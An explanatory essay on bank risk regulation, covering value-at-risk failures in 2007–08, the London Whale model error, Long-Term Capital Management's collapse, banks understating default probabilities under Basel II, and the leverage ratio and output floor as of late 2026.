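In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares by computer, including some run by Goldman Sachs, lost a large part of their value within days. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

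If returns were normally distributed, a fall of 25 standard deviations would happen on about one day in 3 × 10¹³⁷. The universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old. Under a heavy-tailed distribution with tail index 3, such a fall would happen about once in 300 years, which still doesn't explain several in a row. More plausibly, the estimated standard deviation was much too low because it came from a calmer period.

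Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who studied the episode soon afterwards, suggested that one or more large funds had sold their shares quickly. Other funds held similar shares, so they lost money and began selling. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August, which fits this account better than a real fall in the shares' value.

Risk limits can cause the same kind of spiral. Suppose a bank limits a trading desk's one-day VaR to $10 million. If the desk's shares have a daily standard deviation of 1%, it can hold about $430 million of them. If volatility doubles, it can hold only $215 million and has to sell the rest. Ten banks with the same limit and similar shares would have to sell more than $2 billion in total, probably in a falling market. Their sales push prices down further, measured volatility rises again, and the limits force more sales.

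The economist Avinash Persaud warned in 2000 that banks can each behave prudently and still underestimate their losses, because their models treat price moves as independent of what other banks are doing. Most of the past data come from days when the banks weren't all selling, so the data understate the losses on days when they are.

Capital rules can add to the pressure. If volatility doubles and the resulting exceptions raise the multiplier from three to four, the $47 million requirement in the earlier example eventually becomes about $126 million. Averaging VaR over 60 days slows the increase, but the bank still needs more capital just after it has lost some. It can raise money from shareholders, which is hard in a crisis, or sell assets.

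### What the backtests showed in 2007 and 2008

Exceptions came in clusters during the financial crisis. UBS reported dozens over 2007 and 2008, when a correct model would have produced about five. A change in volatility alone could produce this many. If returns are normal and volatility doubles while the model still uses the old figure, losses exceed the VaR on 12% of days. At that rate, a bank would have about 31 exceptions a year and reach the red zone in about four months.

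The Basel Committee foresaw this in 1996. It wrote that a major shift in the markets could cause many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason, and that a supervisor might then simply require the bank to update its model. This is a reasonable way to judge the bank's statisticians, but the bank has still lost the money, and the backtest can show that capital was too low only after the losses have begun.

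Updating the model wouldn't have fixed everything, because much of the loss came from highly rated mortgage securities. Their prices had barely moved in the years before, so historical simulation estimated their risk as low. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) says in its introduction that weaknesses in the old rules had left banks with too little capital for market losses.

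### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, whose value depends on the chance that companies will default. The office invested deposits the bank hadn't lent out. One of its traders in London had built up such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale.

In January 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit. At the end of that month, the bank approved a new model, which cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million and brought it back under the limit. According to a US Senate investigation, the face value of the derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion during the first quarter.

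JPMorgan's investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility estimate. The Basel Committee's 1996 list of possible causes of exceptions includes a very similar mistake, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. In May, the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

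Expected shortfall wouldn't have prevented this, since an error that halves measured volatility also halves expected shortfall. The more basic problem was that the office had developed the model that determined how much risk it could take. Its staff wanted a lower VaR figure, so they had reason to welcome a model that produced one. Both VaR figures were also poor guides to the cost of exiting positions this large, which took months.

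### Why banks are moving to expected shortfall

The market risk rules that the Basel Committee adopted in January 2016 and revised in 2019 replace the 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall. This change adds capital mainly where tails are heavy. If returns are normal, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. If returns follow a power law, the expected shortfall is about 11% higher than the VaR at a tail index of 3 and 26% higher at a tail index of 2, where the tail is heavier.

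The new rules also require banks to base the calculation on a period of severe market stress, so the requirement should fall less in quiet years and rise less in a crisis. For assets that are hard to sell, banks must consider price moves over up to 120 days instead of ten. The multiplier now starts at 1.5 and rises to 2 for ten or more exceptions, according to the framework published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. These changes probably matter as much as the new risk measure. They don't remove the danger of forced selling, because banks can still set traders' daily limits with a VaR based on recent prices.

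Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR, which a supervisor can test just by counting exceptions. Testing expected shortfall requires checking the average size of the worst losses, and a year contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%. If losses have a tail index of 3, the average of six such losses has a standard error of roughly a quarter of the true value, so a supervisor could mistake even a large model error for bad luck.

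Expected shortfall is also harder to test than VaR for a theoretical reason. Forecasters can rank VaR models by a score that, on average, is best for the true VaR. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no such score exists for expected shortfall alone. Researchers have since found ways to score the two measures together, so expected shortfall can be tested, but less simply. The Basel rules avoid the problem by setting capital with expected shortfall but still backtesting VaR. A bank can therefore pass the backtest while badly underestimating the size of its worst losses, which the switch to expected shortfall was mainly meant to capture.

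### Where the new rules stand

Canada and Japan have adopted the new rules. The EU has postponed them twice because the Commission worried that EU banks would be at a disadvantage if American and British banks didn't face the same requirements. The rules are due to apply in the EU from 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029. During that period, a bank whose requirement would rise can use a multiplier that offsets the increase, so some banks may calculate expected shortfall without holding more capital because of it. The European Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object to the relief, according to the June 2026 announcement, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

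The Commission expects the UK to apply the new standard formula from 2027 and the rules for banks' own models from 2028.

American regulators proposed their version in March 2026, which would replace VaR with expected shortfall, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The OCC's summary, *Regulatory Capital* (2026), says it would apply to the largest banks and to others whose trading assets and liabilities are at least $5 billion or exceed 10% of total assets. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that supervisors would approve models one trading desk at a time. A desk with too many exceptions would have to switch to a standard formula, which usually requires more capital. Capital requirements for trading would rise by an estimated 9.2%, although total requirements for the banks covered would fall by 2.4%.

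The rules weren't final at the start of December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*. An investment newsletter, Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026), puts the vote on 10 December.

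## Why did Long-Term Capital Management fail although it measured its risk?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. John Meriwether, a bond trader from the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994. His partners included the Nobel-winning economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The fund calculated value-at-risk much as large banks did, but no regulator set a capital requirement for it, so the partners decided how much capital was enough.

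### Small gains and heavy borrowing

The fund specialised in convergence trades, which are bets that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. For example, investors pay slightly more for the newest 30-year US government bond than for one issued a little earlier, because the newest is easier to sell. This price difference should disappear once the government issues another bond. A trader can therefore buy the older bond and sell the newer one short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. If interest rates rise, both bonds lose about the same value, so the loss on the older bond cancels the gain from shorting the newer one, and the trader profits only if the price difference narrows.

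The gap between these two bonds' yields was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point, according to *Arbitrage*, a 2006 chapter that the sociologist MacKenzie based on interviews with the partners and their rivals. He also describes a trade in interest-rate swaps, contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. LTCM took a $5 billion position and made $35 million, or 0.7%, in eight months or less. Because it put up only $100 million to $125 million of its own money, it earned 28% to 35% on that money. In a McGraw Hill textbook case, one partner compares the strategy to a vacuum cleaner sucking up nickels that others had overlooked.

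LTCM could borrow this much because lenders took the bonds it bought as collateral. They typically lent about 98% of the price of US government bonds, so the fund could hold $100 of bonds with $2 of its own money.

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the official US inquiry, found that the fund began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and $129 billion of assets. It had therefore borrowed about $124 billion, and its assets were about 27 times its capital (the inquiry gives 28). It also held derivatives with a face value of $1.3 trillion, though it could lose far less than that on them.

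### From Russia's default to the rescue

On 17 August 1998, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but frightened investors everywhere moved into the safest and most easily sold assets. In most of its trades, LTCM owned the less popular asset and had shorted the more popular one, so it lost money as the price gaps between the two widened. It lost $550 million on 21 August alone. Over the month, its capital fell from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion.

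On 2 September, Meriwether faxed investors a letter that gave them the news and invited them to put in more money. According to Merton, it was on the internet within minutes. The price of hurricane bonds, a kind of catastrophe bond, fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had become no more likely, because LTCM owned some and traders expected it to sell.

LTCM also had to hand over collateral whenever prices moved against it. Few people were trading, so a wide range of prices was plausible, and the banks on the other side of LTCM's trades chose prices that made it owe more. This cost the fund about $1 billion on stock options, nearly half of its September losses. Sungard's *Case Study* (2006) puts the fund's capital on 22 September at $600 million.

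The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a default would make dozens of firms close out their trades with LTCM at once, and that some markets might stop working for days, so it brought the fund's main creditors together. On 23 September, after an offer from another group of investors fell through, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The previous owners were left with about $400 million.

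No public money went into LTCM. The New York Fed gave the creditors a place to meet and encouraged a deal. They had good reason to agree, since they paid about $260 million each on average, while some expected to lose $300 million to $500 million if the fund defaulted. The Federal Reserve did help them indirectly by cutting interest rates on 15 October, which calmed markets while the new owners still held LTCM's positions.

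### How unlikely was the August loss?

LTCM had told investors to expect its value to vary with a standard deviation of 20% a year. On $4.8 billion of capital, that is $960 million a year, or about $60 million a trading day. Rahl, in *Value-at-Risk*, reports that the fund gave investors a lower daily figure of $45 million. That is close to the daily equivalent of the 14.5% a year that MacKenzie says the fund's risk model produced.

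If daily results are independent, a standard deviation of $45 million a day is about $206 million a month. The August loss of $1.8 billion was almost nine times that. If returns were normally distributed, a loss that large would occur about once in 50 million billion years, or about once in two billion years using the 20% figure. With a tail index of 3 and the $45 million figure, it would still occur only about once in 260 years. As with the hedge funds' losses in August 2007, the estimated standard deviation was probably much too low.

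Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, used public information to reconstruct the fund's value-at-risk and the capital it needed. Jorion concluded that LTCM had severely underestimated its risk, partly because the fund relied on a short price history. Sungard, citing earlier work by Jorion, gives the example of corporate bonds of different credit quality, which had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 over two years. The correlation fell to 0.80 in the 1998 crisis, but it had been as low as 0.75 in 1992.

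This matters because a convergence trade depends on the two assets moving together. If each has standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the trade has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

This is 0.32σ at a correlation of 0.95 and 0.63σ at 0.80. A trader who borrowed as much as seemed safe at 0.95 was therefore taking twice the intended risk when the correlation fell to 0.80.

Jorion's other criticism is that LTCM used the same covariance matrix to choose its positions and to measure their risk. A covariance matrix is a table of how much each asset's price varies and how closely it moves with the others. Suppose a fund can choose from 100 trades that all have a true standard deviation of 10, but its estimates are typically off by 2 in either direction. The ten trades that look safest will have an average estimate of about 6.5. If the fund picks those ten and measures their risk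 with the same estimates, it will understate the risk by about a third, because it has picked the trades whose risk it underestimated most. It can't detect this by recalculating with the same data.

Jorion adds that this method favours trades that look like safe profits in recent data but are bets against extreme events. An obvious example is LTCM's sale of five-year stock options at prices that implied yearly share-price volatility of 20% or more, when actual volatility had been 10% to 13% for several years. Like an insurer in a run of quiet years, LTCM collected more in premiums than it seemed likely to pay out.

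The partners allowed for some error. They raised the standard deviation of one important trade from 12 to 15 and assumed correlations of 0.3 between trades when the data showed 0.1 or less. They also tested the portfolio against events such as a stock market crash. Before the crisis, the fund's returns varied less than its model predicted. But raising an estimate by a quarter is far too little if the estimate comes from unusually calm years.

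### When unrelated trades lose together

A convergence trader wants the two sides of each trade to be closely correlated, but different trades to be independent. In 1998 both conditions failed. LTCM had bets on American mortgages, Italian bonds and pairs of European shares, which seemed to have little in common. One partner told MacKenzie that the correlations between the fund's trades jumped to around 0.7.

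The rise in correlation explains only part of the loss. LTCM had 13 major positions. If they had been equally large and equally risky, a rise in correlation from the assumed 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased the portfolio's standard deviation by only 43%. The loss would then have been about six standard deviations instead of almost nine, which is still practically impossible under a normal distribution. The individual trades must also have moved much further than expected. The American swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on swaps and the yield on government bonds, rose by 0.23 percentage points between early summer and September. This was more than three standard deviations in the model for a period of that length.

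### Imitators with the same trades

MacKenzie argues that imitation made these price moves larger and more closely linked. LTCM's profits had encouraged banks and other hedge funds to copy its strategy, so many held similar positions. In July 1998, Salomon announced that it was closing its American arbitrage desk, and it sold the desk's positions quickly, which moved prices against everyone with the same trades. After Russia's default, other firms had to sell too, some because they had reached their value-at-risk limits. Their sales caused further losses and more forced selling, as happened in August 2007.

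MacKenzie tested this explanation by comparing similar prices in countries where LTCM had made different bets. The table shows how swap spreads changed between June–July and September 1998.

| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Would narrow | 0.40 |
| United States | Would narrow | 0.23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 0.07 |
| France | Would widen | 0.06 |

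Spreads widened most where LTCM and its imitators were trying to get out of bets that spreads would narrow. A move to safer assets alone should have widened spreads by similar amounts everywhere. MacKenzie also points to September 2001, when the terrorist attacks caused another rush to safe assets. Traders then had perhaps a tenth as much money in these strategies, and Meriwether's next fund roughly broke even that month.

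A few countries are a small sample, and the price data came from that next fund, whose managers might prefer to blame other investors. But a former head of arbitrage at Salomon gave much the same account, including the damage his own bank's sales did. It also fits Persaud's warning about models that leave out what other banks are doing.

### Lenders who saw only their own trades

LTCM borrowed from about 75 firms, with securities as collateral, and traded derivatives with about 50. Each firm knew its own business with the fund, but few knew how much LTCM had borrowed in total. To keep its strategy secret, LTCM avoided using the same firm for both sides of a trade.

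Most lenders felt safe because they held collateral that covered what LTCM owed them at the time. They often asked for no extra collateral to cover a sudden price move, and gave little thought to what it would sell for if everyone sold at once. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that lenders had relied too much on the partners' reputations and had relaxed their standards to compete for the fund's business.

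Supervisors missed the danger for a similar reason. They looked for each bank's largest exposures after subtracting collateral, and LTCM hardly appeared among them. The futures regulator had received accounts showing the fund's leverage and more than $1 trillion of derivatives, but it received over 1,000 such statements a year and checked them only for breaches of its own rules. Days before officials visited LTCM in September, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money".

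LTCM's leverage ratio alone might not have alarmed anyone. At the end of 1998, the five largest American investment banks also had assets averaging 27 times their capital. But the securities regulator said the banks' assets were less volatile than LTCM's, and the banks had other sources of income and funding.

### Would the trades have recovered?

Meriwether's letter of 2 September described the fund's opportunities as "among the best that LTCM has ever seen". The partners argued that wider price gaps meant larger profits when prices eventually converged, and for some trades they were right. Royal Dutch and Shell were two companies that shared the income of one oil business in a fixed ratio, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch's shares cost about 8% more relative to Shell's than that ratio implied. LTCM bet that this premium would shrink. It rose above 17% in the crisis, then vanished in spring 2001.

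Suppose a fund bought $1 billion of Shell shares and sold the matching Royal Dutch shares short at the 8% premium. If Shell's price stayed the same, the fund would be down about $90 million at a premium of 17%, and up $80 million once the premium disappeared. A fund with $70 million of capital behind the trade would therefore be ruined before it could collect the profit. Ruin is an absorbing state in ruin theory, so a firm that has had to close can't recover even if it correctly predicted where prices would end up.

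LTCM had tried to give itself time by requiring investors to leave their money in for at least three years, but its lenders could demand more collateral every day. Sungard observes that a fund can rely on its capital only for as long as its least patient provider is willing to wait. As in a bank run, each lender had a reason to get its money out before the others did.

The partners' argument also has weaknesses. The dividends on the Royal Dutch and Shell trade didn't cover its borrowing costs, so waiting cost the fund money. Some losses were permanent, such as those on a merger that the two companies called off in August.

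More capital would have helped. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions. If it had kept that money, it would have begun 1998 with $7.5 billion of capital and assets about 17 times that amount. The same $4.2 billion of losses would have left it with $3.3 billion, and its lenders might not have panicked.

### What the official inquiry changed

The President's Working Group consisted of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the securities regulator and the futures regulator. It recommended that large hedge funds publish information about their risks every quarter, and that listed companies disclose their exposure to highly leveraged firms. It also wanted banks to examine borrowers more carefully and to test what would happen to their loans in extreme markets.

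It preferred to rely on lenders rather than recommend capital requirements for hedge funds, partly because a simple limit on leverage might push the funds into riskier assets. However, it acknowledged that no firm has an incentive to limit its own risk to protect others.

The changes that didn't need legislation came quickly. By October 1999, according to GAO, bank supervisors had issued new guidance to their examiners, and 12 large banks and securities firms had published proposals for managing these risks better. Hedge funds were giving their lenders more information. According to *Hedge Fund Leverage Report Released* (Baker, 2000), an international group that reported in April 2000 also called for better disclosure and risk management but neither endorsed nor ruled out direct regulation.

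Congress acted more slowly. In 2005 it strengthened the right of a bankrupt firm's trading partners to cancel their contracts and sell collateral immediately. The inquiry had recommended this to stop one failure from causing others, but it conceded that many firms using the right at once could push prices down further, which the New York Fed had feared in 1998. Congress never required hedge funds to publish the information the inquiry wanted, though a 2010 law made the managers of larger funds register and report to regulators confidentially.

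The inquiry also recommended giving regulators more information about the unregulated subsidiaries of securities firms, which had done much of the business with LTCM. GAO went further and wanted regulators to set capital requirements for those subsidiaries. At four large securities firms, the share of assets outside the regulated part of the business had risen from 22% in 1994 to 41% in 1998. Greenspan declined to endorse even the inquiry's proposal, and Federal Reserve officials warned that more regulation might lead lenders to expect a government rescue.

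## Can regulators trust banks' own estimates of credit risk?

LTCM's partners decided for themselves how much capital was enough. Banks have had less freedom since 1988, when the Basel Committee agreed on its first capital standard, Basel I. But its successor, Basel II, let large banks supply the most important number in calculating the capital required for credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay.

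### From five risk weights to a bank's own models

Basel I sorted assets into groups with risk weights of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100%. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight and added up the results, and it needed capital equal to 8% of the total. A £100 loan to the government of a rich country usually required no capital, a £100 mortgage required £4, and a £100 loan to a company required £8.

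The company's risk weight was 100% whether it was a profitable manufacturer or a struggling restaurant chain. The bank could charge the restaurant chain more interest without needing more capital, which gave it a reason to prefer the riskier loan.

Basel II, which reached German banks in 2007, tried to fix this. A bank could stay with the standard approach, which kept fixed weights for most company loans, or use the internal ratings-based approach and calculate the weights from its own models once its supervisor had approved them. In the simpler version of the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates only each borrower's probability of default over the next year. In the advanced version, it also estimates the amount owed at default, the loan's maturity, and the loss given default, which is the share of the loan it would lose. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann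 and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters.

### The one-factor formula

The Basel formula converts these estimates into a capital requirement. It treats each borrower's fortunes as depending on the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and the borrower's own luck. In a large, varied portfolio the luck averages out, so only the economy can cause an unexpected loss. The capital has to cover losses in an economy so bad that it occurs once in a thousand years, the 99.9% level discussed earlier.

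Let PD be the probability of default, LGD the loss given default and *R* the correlation between borrowers. Before an adjustment for maturity, the capital per unit lent is

LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √*R* × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − PD],

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

For example, a corporate loan might have a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%. The borrower defaults if its combined score falls below −2.33, which happens 1% of the time. At this PD, the rules set *R* at about 0.19. In the 1-in-1,000 economy, the shared factor is −3.09 and contributes √0.19 × −3.09, or about −1.36, to every borrower's score. The borrower then needs less bad luck of its own to default, so the probability rises from 1% to 14%. The formula subtracts the original 1%, because interest and provisions should cover the losses a bank expects. The bank needs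 capital for the other 13%, and 45% of that is about 5.9% of the loan.

| Reported PD | Default rate in the 1-in-1,000 economy | Capital, % of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.2 |
| 0.75% | 12.2% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 5.9 |
| 2% | 19.0% | 7.7 |

A bank that reports a PD of 0.75% instead of 1% therefore needs capital equal to 5.1% of the loan instead of 5.9%, about an eighth less. The saving is largest for borrowers that already look safe. Lowering a PD from 0.5% to 0.1% saves 2.7 of capital per 100 lent, while lowering one from 2% to 1% saves 1.8.

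Banks can't choose the correlation *R*, which the rules lower from 0.24 for the safest companies to 0.12 for the riskiest, but the Basel Committee could be wrong about it. If the true correlation in the example were 0.30, the loan would need 9.6% capital instead of 5.9%, even if the bank estimated PD honestly.

### What German banks reported

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012 to test whether banks report honest probabilities of default (PDs). Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under fixed risk weights. The bank reported a PD for both kinds, but the PD affected its capital requirement only for loans under its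 own models.

Many companies borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each approach. A PD describes the company and not the loan, so both banks were estimating the same thing. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting the difference would raise the requirement from 5.2% of an unsecured loan to between 5.9% and 6.1%. (These figures include the maturity adjustment.)

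The comparison with actual defaults is also striking. The table covers all the loans made by the 45 banks, though the interest rates come from a much smaller sample.

| | Average reported PD | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans under the banks' own models | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Loans still under fixed weights | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk. The banks' supervisors couldn't have noticed the higher rates, because the register doesn't record them.

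Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had reported the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of the loans. They split the loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100, using reported PD | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
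|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The group that looked safest accounted for €24.4 billion of the shortfall. Imprecise models would produce part of this pattern even if banks reported honestly, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts the most over-optimistic estimates in the lowest group. But sorting would also put the most pessimistic estimates in the highest group, so that group should have had fewer defaults than reported, and it had 20% more. The €34.7 billion is best read as the total gap between reports and outcomes, only some of which came from the incentive to save capital.

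### Did it happen more where it paid more?

If banks were understating probabilities of default (PDs) in response to the capital rules, the bias should be larger where a low PD benefited them more, and it mostly was. Behn and colleagues found that banks with less capital reported lower PDs than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income. But among the 45 banks, larger ones understated PDs less than smaller ones.

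The problem was concentrated in new lending. Among loans under the banks' own models, estimates for those made in the year after Basel II began understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for those made in the year before. Loans under fixed weights showed no such difference. When an existing loan moved to the model-based approach, its estimated probability of default barely changed, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered the estimates on old loans, which supervisors would have noticed.

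One plausible explanation is that loan officers stopped recording bad news that only they knew, such as doubts about a company's managers. The approved model would stay the same, but its inputs would be more optimistic. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. For the same reason, they doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem.

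The 45 banks also expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept fixed weights. Some of this lending may have been useful, and Behn and colleagues don't assess whether the reform did more harm than good. But the reform helped the largest banks, which do the most damage when they fail, grow at the expense of smaller ones.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found similar evidence in the United States by comparing the estimates of banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Their estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, so they were less informative as well as more biased.

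### The banks' defence

Banks reply that careful modellers can disagree. Their data may cover a deep recession or only good years, and they may estimate default risk for the coming year or average it over the business cycle. The Basel Committee compared large banks in 2013 and found that up to three-quarters of the variation in their credit risk weights came from differences in what they owned. The rest came from differences in practice among banks and supervisors, which for a few outliers were enough to move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

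Recorded PDs can also be biased even if no bank manipulates its estimates. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one with the most optimistic estimate will probably offer the best terms and win the business. The register then records only that bank's PD. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they think the higher interest rates count against it as the main explanation, because a bank that believed a borrower was unusually safe should have charged it less.

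*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) proposes a cleaner test of whether banks underestimate risk deliberately or by mistake. Deliberate underestimates should become more common when capital rules tighten or demand for loans rises, because banks then gain more from them, while honest mistakes should not. The German and American results on weakly capitalised banks fit deliberate underestimation better, though a weak bank might also just be bad at modelling.

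A supervisor can rarely tell whether a single credit model understates risk. A trading model makes a forecast every day, but a credit model forecasts defaults over a year. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 companies and reports a default probability of 0.1% when the truth is 0.2%. Its model predicts one default a year, and it will have two on average. If the supervisor objects only at four or more defaults, which an accurate model would see about 2% of the time, it will catch the error in only one year out of seven. Defaults also tend to cluster in recessions, so a bad year is even weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Behn and colleagues could pool nearly 240,000 observations from all the banks, while supervisors were checking hundreds of models one at a time.

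Colliard's preferred remedy is to penalise a bank whose losses are much higher than its model implied, as the backtesting rules do for trading. This works badly for tail risk. If two models differ only in how they treat a catastrophe, the optimistic one will seem accurate until the catastrophe bankrupts the bank, when the bank can no longer pay a penalty. (A regulator who relied on AI developers' own estimates of catastrophic risk would face the same problem.) Colliard's next-best option is to make capital requirements less sensitive to what banks report.

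### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total exposure, including some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. It doesn't depend on the risk the bank reports. Basel III, the package of rules that followed the 2008 crisis, set a minimum ratio of 3%.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with an average risk weight of 20%. Its risk-weighted assets are 20, so the 8% rule requires capital of only 1.6. The leverage ratio requires 3, setting aside a slight difference in how the two rules define capital. The risk-weighted rule is stricter only when the average weight exceeds 37.5%.

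Such low requirements were a problem before the crisis. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, report that the largest European banks had median leverage of about 33 times their common equity, the capital that belongs to ordinary shareholders. Some reached 50 times, where a 2% fall in asset values wipes out the equity. Many heavily indebted banks had reported strong risk-weighted ratios.

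The usual objection to a rule that ignores risk is that it encourages banks to take more of it. The bank in the example, which needs 3 of capital anyway, could sell 17.5 of government bonds with a zero risk weight and lend the money to companies at a 100% risk weight without needing more capital.

Acosta Smith and colleagues looked for this behaviour in EU banks between 2005 and 2014. They compared banks with leverage ratios below the 3% minimum with banks above it, before and after the Basel Committee announced the leverage ratio requirement at the end of 2009. Banks below the minimum increased their risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets more than the other banks did. An increase of that size would raise the risk-weighted requirement of the bank in the example by at most 0.2, while the leverage ratio adds 1.4 of capital.

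They then estimated how capital and risk-taking affect a bank's chance of distress. The extra capital lowered that chance far more than the extra risk-taking raised it. Distress became less likely with a minimum of 3%, 4% or 5%, even when they assumed that banks would take on three times as much extra risk as the data showed.

I would put more weight on the direction of this result than on its size.

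The study measures risk with risk-weighted assets, which many banks calculate from their own models, so it could miss some of the extra risk. It could also overstate the extra risk, because banks with little capital in 2009 were often weak, and their loans may have deteriorated during the euro crisis without the banks choosing to take more risk.

In a theoretical model by Colliard, a leverage ratio can give riskier banks more reason to report low risk. The ratio restricts lending mainly by banks with safe assets, which pushes up interest rates on loans. Riskier banks, for which the ratio isn't the binding rule, then gain more by reporting low risk and lending more. Nobody has shown that the effect is large.

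Banks can also lower their reported leverage by briefly shrinking their balance sheets when it is measured. Many European banks used to calculate their leverage ratio from their balance sheet on the last day of each quarter. American banks used daily averages, so they had no such reason to shrink at quarter-end. In 2015 the economist Benjamin Munyan found that foreign banks, mostly European, withdrew about $170 billion from an American market for short-term secured borrowing at each quarter-end and came back soon afterwards. The obvious solution is to use averages everywhere. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would use averages for several measures, now taken at year-end, that determine an extra capital requirement for the largest American banks.

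### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee added a new limit on banks' own credit models and raised the minimum probability of default (PD) for companies from 0.03% to 0.05%. The higher minimum would have done little in Germany, where the safest-looking group of loans already had an average reported PD of 0.06%, though 0.53% of them actually defaulted.

The new limit, the output floor, is stronger. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives 100 and the bank's models give 50, the bank must use 72.5, and its capital requirement rises from 4 to 5.8.

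Most German companies have no credit rating, so an unsecured loan to one has a standard weight of 100%. A bank that made only such loans would need at least €5.80 of capital per €100 under the full floor. That is close to the €6.10 implied by actual defaults in the safest-looking group, and about three times the €1.90 implied by the banks' own PDs. But the floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank with high model-based weights on its other assets could still understate the risk of these loans without hitting the floor.

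### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The EU has applied the output floor since January 2025, starting at 50% and rising to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. However, until the end of 2032, a bank can use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company in the floor calculation if its own PD estimate for the company is no more than 0.5%. With the floor at 72.5%, this reduces the minimum in the German example from €5.80 to about €3.80. It also makes the floor depend partly on banks' own estimates, although the floor is meant to limit reliance on them. The EU's minimum leverage ratio is 3%.

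The UK's new credit rules are due to start on 1 January 2027, with a floor of 60% that rises to 72.5% in 2030. The UK set its minimum leverage ratio at 3.25% in 2017, but excluded banks' deposits at the central bank from the calculation.

The United States is moving away from internal credit models altogether. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements with both the standard approach and their own models, and must meet the stricter result. The March 2026 proposals would replace this with a single set of standard calculations. Risk weights would depend, for example, on a mortgage's size relative to the home's value or on a company's creditworthiness. American law stops regulators from relying on credit ratings, so banks would still have to judge creditworthiness themselves, but they could no longer feed their own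 PDs into a formula.

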